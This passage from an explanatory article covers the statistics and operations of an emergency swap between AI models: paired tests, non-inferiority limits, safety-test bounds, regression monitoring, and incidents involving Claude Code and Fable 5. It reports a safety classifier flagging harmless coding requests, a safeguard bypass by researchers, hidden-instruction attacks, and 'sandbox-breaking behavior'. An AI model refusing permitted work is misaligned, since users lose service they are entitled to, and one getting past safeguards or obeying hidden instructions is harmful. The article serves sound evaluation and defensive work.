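The shop can't expect to detect a loss that small, because it has hundreds of requests, not 20,000, and is comparing different models, whereas Amazon compared versions of the same one. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that any two leading models that each scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. The flip rate is lower, because two different answers can both be wrong. Xu and Wu recorded flips on 9% to 24% of questions in single attempts by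 successive GPT models. That is still several times the rate Amazon saw when it reran one model, and extra flips that could go either way make a real loss harder to detect.

### How many requests the test needs

The required number depends on the flip rate f and on the size of the drop d that the shop wants to detect, both written as fractions:

N ≈ 6.2 × f / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 is the cut-off for that false-alarm rate and 0.842 is the margin added to reach that chance of detection.

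| Real drop in accuracy | Requests needed at a 10% flip rate | Requests needed at a 25% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 620 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 15,500 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many requests. A team with a few hundred stored requests can therefore detect a drop of about five points, but will probably miss a much smaller one. The engineer won't know the flip rate beforehand, but can estimate it roughly from the first hundred requests.

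In Xu and Wu's data, the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered accuracy by about four points on both the 300 instruction-following prompts and the 100 mathematics problems. In the single attempts that Xu and Wu drew at random, 47 instruction-following prompts went from right to wrong and 25 went from wrong to right. The exact test gives a p of about 0.006, so one run would have been enough to detect the decline. On the mathematics problems, the split was 10 to 6 and p is about 0.23, so an engineer with only those 100 problems would have missed an equally real decline.

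The single run also exaggerated the loss on the instruction-following prompts, at 7.3 points instead of 3.9. Small tests often exaggerate the losses they detect, because only a large measured loss counts as significant. Such a result is good evidence of a decline but only a rough guide to its size.

Checking the result after every 50 requests and stopping as soon as p falls below 5% makes a test weaker than its number of requests suggests, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. According to Kotawala, a test that stays valid however often someone checks it needs about twice as many questions. Fixing the number of requests in advance is simpler.

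The other mistake is to rely on questions that resemble each other. Kotawala compared two models next to each other in a public ranking and found that 432 questions would be enough to tell them apart if the questions were independent. But the difference between the models came mostly from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621. If the shop's 400 requests are 40 questions each worded ten ways, they provide much less evidence than questions from 400 different customers.

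### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose the engineer tests only 50 requests. Five go from right to wrong, four go from wrong to right, and p is 0.5. It would be a mistake to record "no significant difference" and stop there, because a test this small can miss a real drop in quality.

But a test of 50 requests would rarely detect a difference even if there were one. For p to fall below 5%, at least five requests must go from right to wrong with none going the other way, which is a ten-point loss. If the replacement were five points worse and a fifth of the results changed between right and wrong, the test would detect the loss only about one time in nine. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) makes the same calculation for a two-sided test on 60 tasks, where significance requires at least six changes, all in one direction, so no effect below ten points can be significant.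 *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a nonsignificant result is as consistent with a test that was too small as with two equally good models.

It is better to test whether the loss in quality or safety could be larger than the business can accept. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug trials use it to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends it for a candidate model that has a practical advantage over the current one, such as lower cost. An emergency replacement has such an advantage because it is available when the old model is not.

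The shop first decides the largest loss it would accept, say three points. It then calculates the highest loss that is reasonably consistent with the data:

Upper limit = d + 1.645 × √[(f − d²) / N]

Here d is the measured loss, f the measured flip rate and N the number of requests. The replacement passes if the upper limit is below three points. This table shows four possible results:

| Requests | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Measured loss | p | Upper limit | Result with a 3-point limit |
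|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 2.0 points | 0.50 | 11.9 points | Not a pass |
| 400 | 28 | 12 | 4.0 points | 0.008 | 6.6 points | Not a pass, and clearly worse |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 0 points | 0.53 | 1.9 points | Pass |
| 4,000 | 240 | 180 | 1.5 points | 0.002 | 2.3 points | Pass, though clearly worse |

The tests on 50 and 1,000 requests both found no significant difference, but the smaller one cannot rule out a loss of almost 12 points. On 4,000 requests, the replacement is almost certainly worse, but the loss is small enough to be acceptable to the shop. To plan a test, the engineer can still use the sample-size formula, with the acceptable loss in place of the drop. With a 14% flip rate and a three-point limit, a replacement that is truly as good as the primary model needs about 960 requests for an 80% chance of passing.

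The shop has to choose its limit before it sees the results, or the engineer will be inclined to choose one that the replacement meets. The limit should depend on what mistakes cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points for its comparisons and advises a smaller limit where a wrong action costs much more than having a person review the case. It also uses 1.96 instead of 1.645, which halves the chance of passing a model just outside the limit. The shop might accept five points on product questions for one weekend, and one point on returns if the replacement will stay.

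A replacement that fails the test may still be better than no answer while the primary model is down. The test result is more useful for deciding how long the shop keeps the replacement and which uses it allows than whether to use it at all. The true drop in quality may also be larger than the measured one if an automated grader approved some wrong answers.

### What a clean safety test proves

Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests, so the shop should measure needless refusals and harmful answers separately. The paired test works well for needless refusals, which are usually common enough to count. Harmful answers are harder to measure because a decent model may give none in the whole test.

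Suppose the replacement handles 300 harmful requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of n clean results in a row would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the number of clean tests needed for different rates. The last column follows from the same formula.

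| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Chance that a model with this rate passes 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 97% |

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests will probably pass a test of 300 requests. One failure in 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. By the same arithmetic, 20 clean answers in the format check rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

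If each bad action costs $5,000, the replacement breaks even at one bad action in 10,000. Proving that its rate is lower than that would take about 30,000 tests with no bad actions, and nobody will run that many in the first hours.

Showing that one model is safer than another is even harder. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no rare failures, so the results can't show which model fails less. Kaur calculates that even for a fairly common harm, an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate.

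The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and safety tests often contain many versions of the same request. Kaur gives a standard correction, in which m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ measures how strongly their results go together:

Effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide.

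Repeating each prompt is still useful because the model's response can vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B 20 times on each harmful prompt and found that a single run misrepresented the model's usual response for about 7.5% of prompts. Three runs were enough for 95% agreement. The shop could therefore run each prompt three times, but it should report how many prompts failed at least once, and not treat 100 prompts as 300 tests.

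The most important limitation is that the bound holds only for requests like those tested. A replacement could refuse all 300 harmful requests written in plain English but obey every instruction hidden in a photographed receipt, and the test would not detect this. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The shop's own log of past abuse may be a better source of real attacks.

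A skilled person who tries to break the replacement may provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Kaur gives an invented example of an attacker who would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that attacker provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response, when the harm being tested for occurs once in 1,000 requests. But the whole attempt counts as one test, even if it involves 100 messages, because each message builds on the last. A failed attack is also hard to interpret unless the team knows how often its testers would succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and few teams know this.

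### Reading the disagreements

In the example of 400 requests, the models disagree on 40. At three minutes per request, someone from customer support can read both answers to those 40 requests in two hours, ideally without knowing which model wrote which. The reader will find some answers that the grader marked wrongly. If the corrected split is 22 to 14, for instance, p rises to about 0.12, and the evidence of a loss is much weaker.

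To keep the correction fair, the reader should treat gains and losses alike, because someone who hopes to keep the replacement may look for excuses only among its 28 losses. Reading about 20 answers that the grader approved from both models can also uncover mistakes that the grader missed in both, which won't appear among the disagreements.

Some flips are due to chance. Only about half of the losses in Xu and Wu's single attempts were on questions where performance had reliably declined. For many of the shop's 28 losses, the engineer can tell a real decline from chance by asking the replacement the same question five more times. A failure that recurs all six times is worth fixing, but if the replacement gets a question wrong only once in six, the old model may have been just as unreliable on it.

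The reader can also see what the losses have in common. Suppose ten of the 40 disagreements concern refunds, and nine of those are losses. If refunds were the only topic checked, the p-value would be about 0.01. But if the engineer looked through eight topics and picked the worst, the probability that at least one would look this bad by chance is closer to 8%. Kübler and colleagues offer a test for this situation that simulates coin tosses for every topic and records the worst result each time.

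For refunds, the shop needn't wait for that calculation. If all nine answers leave out the condition that the coat must be unworn, the cause is probably one missing line in the prompt. The engineer can send refund questions to staff, add the line and test again. The second test should use refund questions the engineer hasn't read, because the new prompt will almost certainly correct the nine answers it was written to fix, even if it still fails on other questions.

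## Finding a late regression and ending the emergency

A test of a few hundred requests can miss a one- or two-point drop in score, and it can't reveal faults on types of requests missing from the test set. Customers and staff are the first to encounter these regressions, often weeks after the outage, when few people still connect a bad answer with the model swap.

### How late regressions come to light

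Complaints are the most obvious sign, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the replacement gives 60 more wrong answers a week than the primary model did, and one in twenty customers who get a wrong answer complains. That adds three complaints to the usual 40 a week, a number that often varies by about six. Some customers also don't know the answer is wrong. A customer wrongly told that she has sixty days to return her coat complains only when the shop refuses to take it back.

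Staff corrections come sooner. If employees edit the model's drafts before publishing them, the share of drafts they rewrite can be used to measure quality without extra work. This covers the shop's product descriptions but not its live chat, where staff don't review answers before customers see them.

In a chat, the customer's next message can show that something went wrong, such as when they rephrase a question or ask for a human. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts these messages into four groups: satisfied, needs clarification, wrong answer, or wants a different approach. The paper reports that the program is right 98.8% of the time. But the program would count the customer with the coat as satisfied. It also doesn't suit agents, which often work for another program and succeed or fail only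 at the end of a long task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who found that in automated work, drops in quality are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

At the shop, the downstream sign might be a refund that doesn't match any order, which the accounts department finds at the end of the month. Errors like this show up late, but the shop can trace them to particular answers. Of these methods, only an audit, in which someone checks a sample of old answers against the policy, can find mistakes nobody has noticed.

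*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest, with more false alarms than in the other services (11.0% against 3.8%). Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which explains part of the gap. Lower-quality answers were the main symptom in only 10.7% of the serious incidents. Most of the other serious incidents involved slow service or failed deployments, which monitors detect more easily, so people probably found a larger share of the quality problems than of incidents overall.

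An operator needs several of these signals. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which no single standard measurement detected more than two of seven kinds of failure.

### Three regressions in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that the programming tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes:

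| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change because, at high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and although Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, most people kept the default. Anthropic had seen the drop in quality in its tests but misjudged how much it would matter to users. InfoQ's statement that internal tests failed to catch any of the three problems is therefore too strong for this one.

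The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, to save time. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude continued to edit files without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools.

This change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a short test wouldn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version, and they took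 more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was meant to suit a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A single bad result among many evaluations can be chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, but the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

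The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It says specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing first. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in that audit. An operator can still copy the method by counting how often a model looks something up before it acts, which requires no grading.

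Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes. It will test changes that might lower quality during a soak period before wider release, so that slow faults have time to appear, and then release them to users gradually.

These were planned changes to the software around the models, and the models themselves stayed the same. The case shows how detection can fail, but not how often model swaps do harm. An operator with fewer users and testers than Anthropic would probably notice a similar fault later, although after a swap it would at least know which date to start looking from.

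Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a similar experience with three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The company's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on its live systems, but such tests might not have detected the 2026 problems, which didn't affect the API.

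### How long detection takes

Suppose the shop grades 200 randomly chosen answers a day, and 5% of them normally fail. It checks for a regression once a day and wants a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at each check, which works out to one about every three years. The usual standard, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, would produce one about every three weeks, and staff would soon ignore the alarm.

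The number of graded answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise is:

N = [3.09 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal failure rate and p₁ is the new one. The 3.09 sets the false-alarm rate at one in 1,000 checks, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. If failures rise from 5% to 8%, the check needs (0.673 + 0.228)² / 0.03², or about 900 answers.

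Now suppose the replacement is worse only on refunds, which make up 5% of traffic, and their failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25%, or 6%, which is much harder to distinguish from the usual 5%.

| Where the shop looks | Rise in failures | Graded answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, general decline | 5% to 8% | 900 | 4 to 5 days |
| All requests, decline only in refunds | 5% to 6% | 7,600 | 38 days |
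| Refunds only, 10 a day | 5% to 25% | 27 | About 3 days |

The formula is rough for numbers as small as 27. An exact calculation gives 40 answers, or four days, still more than a month before the overall rate would reveal the problem. If the shop graded 40 refund answers a day instead of 10, one day would be enough. Watching more types of request separately causes more false alarms. With 20 types, the shop should expect about one every 50 days.

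These times assume the grader makes no mistakes. Verint's grader approved more than a third of wrong answers and rejected nearly a tenth of correct ones. With that grader, a rise in the true error rate from 5% to 8% would appear as a rise from about 12.2% to 13.7%, and the shop would need about 6,700 answers, or 33 days, to detect it. A better grader can therefore save more time than a larger sample.

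The formula also treats the normal failure rate as known. If the shop estimated its 5% from 400 stored answers, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%, and an error that size could cause a false alarm or hide a real decline.

The replacement may also get worse later, for example after its provider updates it, and nobody will know when to start counting failures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, in which a program tracks a series of scores and raises an alarm when their pattern changes. One standard method keeps a running total that never falls below zero. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 8%, each failed answer adds 0.47 to the total and each good one subtracts 0.032. On a normal day, 10 failures add 4.7 and 190 good answers subtract 6.1, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. At an 8% failure rate,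 it rises by about 1.6 a day and passes an alarm level of 7 in four or five days.

The same paper cautions that a fixed baseline may not be adequate if an agent learns or its inputs change. In December, the shop's customers ask more complicated questions about returning gifts, so failures might rise with any model. Running the stored evaluation set every week helps to show whether the model has got worse or customers' questions have got harder, because the stored questions stay the same.

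### The monitoring plan

For the first month after the swap, the shop's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Daily sample | 200 answers: 40 on refunds, 40 on complaints, 120 on everything else |
| Reading by a person | 20 answers a day in the first week, then half an hour a week |
| Stored questions | The whole evaluation set, once a week |
| Alarms | Failures by type, drafts rewritten by staff, order lookups per conversation |
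| Share of traffic | New conversations divided between two models once a second is available |
| Owner | The head of customer support, with a named deputy |

Since refunds make up 20% of this sample but only 5% of the traffic, the shop has to weight each type's results by its share of traffic. If refund failures rose to 25% and the rest stayed at 5%, a simple average of the sample would give an overall failure rate of 9% instead of 6%.

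The types should reflect the kind of output as well as the topic. In its small trial of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* found that database and login functions stayed stable while tasks with structured output changed more. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

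The operator of the personal assistant that Wu studied spent half an hour a week reading its output as a user would, without writing any code, and kept finding more silent failures than the automated checks did. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output also found real regressions, but it had faults too, including one that made it report that an answer was cut off when it wasn't.

Alarms need testing too. Wu found 67 checks that had run no code for months and had passed every time. Wu discovered the fault by deliberately breaking something and seeing that a new check didn't react. The shop can similarly put the sixty-day answer into the day's sample and see whether the grader rejects it. To test the alarm itself, it can add enough wrong answers to cross the limit and check that the message reaches the owner's phone. In another of Wu's incidents, the system's gateway was down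 for nine hours and three alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter blocked it.

Before a planned migration, many teams use a canary release: they send a small share of live traffic to the new model and increase that share only if the results hold up. An emergency swap skips this step, but the shop can still do it afterwards. Once the primary model or a better candidate is available, the shop can send it 10% of new conversations and leave the rest on the replacement. Both models then handle the same kinds of December questions, and if the new choice is worse, only one customer in ten gets it. Splitting traffic by conversation rather than by request keeps each conversation on one model.

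Such a comparison needs many graded answers because both failure rates are uncertain. To distinguish a 5% failure rate from an 8% one with a single test at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 830 answers from each model. At 100 a day from each, that takes just over eight days. Whether a canary release catches a problem also depends on what the team measures. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and its bugs still reached the public.

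The owner receives the alarms, can restrict or switch off the replacement without asking anyone else, and renews or ends the time-limited approval. Without a named owner, a report may go from one team to another. Among the Microsoft incidents Chen and colleagues studied, 14.3% of those reported by people had to move to another team, compared with 9.3% of those detected by monitors. A customer's complaint that the assistant "seems worse" could belong to support, engineering or the model's provider.

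### Accepting or repairing the replacement

An emergency swap ends when the team accepts the replacement, repairs it or goes back to the primary model. If nobody decides, the replacement stays, as it did for the Cosmic customers whose agents remained on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 became available again.

Accepting the replacement requires running the tests that the engineer skipped on Saturday, such as those for harmful requests and long conversations. It also requires a stricter limit on lost quality, because the loss will now last for months instead of a weekend. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends grading the new answers by the same rules as the old ones, then accepting or reversing the change and recording the decision.

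After acceptance, the replacement becomes the shop's new primary model, and its answers become a new baseline. The shop then needs to test another model as its fallback. It should also keep the old baseline, because if it only compares each model with the one just before it, three swaps that each lose two points would all pass a three-point limit and leave the product six points worse.

Repair makes sense when the failures have a common cause, such as a missing line in the refund prompt or a threshold set for another model's scores. But a repair can also do damage. Anthropic limited answer length to adjust Claude Code to a new model, and the limit lowered quality on the old one as well. Anthropic now tells its developers to apply such adjustments only to the model they are meant for. After any repair, the shop should run the whole evaluation set, because a new line about refunds could change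 the answers about exchanges.

Repairs can also go on indefinitely, with each one fixing the answers to a few questions and leaving others wrong. It helps to set a deadline for them in the plan. If the replacement still fails its tests by then and the primary model isn't coming back, the shop can try the next candidate on its list or return that work to staff.

### Returning is also a swap

Returning to the primary model can also cause problems, even though the shop built its product on that model and has a baseline for it. The model may have changed while the replacement was in use, and so may the shop's own software. If the engineer lowered the complaints threshold from 80 to 65 to suit the replacement and forgets to raise it again, the manager will get too many messages after the return. The engineer has to restore the prompt, request settings, thresholds and parser together.

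Someone should also check that the reversal worked. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the instruction to write less from Claude Code's system prompt, a Reddit user reported that it was still there, according to InfoQ.

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of a model that came back different, returning from its June suspension on 1 July 2026 with a new safety classifier. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and their report led to the government's order. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so some customers who had moved from Opus back to Fable were still getting answers from Opus.

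Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after its return. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, reports the share of tasks each model completed on a single attempt:

| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | About 65% | 54.8% |
| Connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from production data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
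| Professional services tasks for agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in debugging. A consulting firm that checked the returned model on its own work would probably have found nothing wrong. But a company whose product diagnoses faults in live software could have lost more than a quarter of its successful results. Mercor attributes the decline to the new classifier, which fits Anthropic's warning. However, Mercor doesn't report how many requests Opus 4.8 answered, so other changes may have contributed.

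For most software work, returning to Fable 5 was still the better choice. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the same test, 9.5 points below the returned Fable 5. Mercor gives no separate debugging score for Opus 4.8, so the company that diagnoses faults would have had to compare the two models itself. It would also have needed its own baseline from before 12 June to know how much performance it had lost.

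The safeguards kept changing after July. The August update that cut biology-related fallbacks kept the same model name. Fable 5.1 followed in September with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. A customer who tested Fable in July and decided to stay on Opus had reason to test again by November. A baseline should therefore include the date it was recorded as well as the model's name.

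When the original model returns, it is simpler to start new conversations on it and let existing ones finish on the replacement. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that if a user goes back to Fable after a block, the classifier may block the conversation again because the original request is still in it. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

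### Reviewing what the replacement produced

Ending the swap doesn't correct the mistakes the replacement already made. The shop can use its logs to identify the replacement's answers. Suppose there are 3,000, and the primary model is available again. The shop can then send the stored requests to the primary model and compare its answers with those that customers received.

The replay has to run without access to real tools, or the model may issue the same refunds a second time. It also has to use the returns policy and order records as they were at the time. Otherwise an answer that was correct on Saturday may look wrong because the parcel has since arrived.

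If the two models disagree on 400 of the 3,000 requests, reading all 400 takes about 20 hours at three minutes each. The reviewer can start with refunds and with customers who still have time to act, such as someone who believes she has another month to send back a coat. Both models may also have made the same mistakes in the 2,600 answers on which they agree. If someone reads 100 of these at random and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, but up to 78 answers could still be wrong.

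If the primary model is permanently unavailable, the shop can replay the requests on another tested model, or have a person or a grader check the old answers against the policy.

The review depends on stored conversations, so each operator has to balance users' privacy against its ability to investigate faults. In 2025, Anthropic's rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which protected users but slowed the search for the bugs. An operator deciding how long to keep conversations can consider how long a fault is likely to go undetected. If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days and a fault in refunds takes 38 days to detect, it can no longer find the first customers affected.

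Once the shop knows which customers received a wrong answer, it can send them the correct one. If a customer has already relied on a promise, the shop may have to keep it, as Air Canada's case suggests. The shop should also look for customers who got no answer or a needless refusal, because they may have left without complaining.

Some effects remain in the shop's systems after the primary model returns. The replacement may have closed complaints, labelled orders, written product descriptions or saved summaries of customers' problems, and other software will keep using those records. Wu describes how error messages from a failed request ended up in a store of research notes. The model that read the notes mistook the errors for news and sent the user an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Correcting that analysis would not have removed the cause, so Wu's team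 had to keep error messages out of the stored data.

The shop should therefore search for everything the replacement wrote to a database, a cache or a customer's file, and correct or delete what is wrong. It should also remove the replacement's answers from any data it uses to train or test models, unless someone has checked them.

Each confirmed mistake can then become a new question in the evaluation set. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully prevented any of them. For 13 of the 15, the checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the failures of the same kind.
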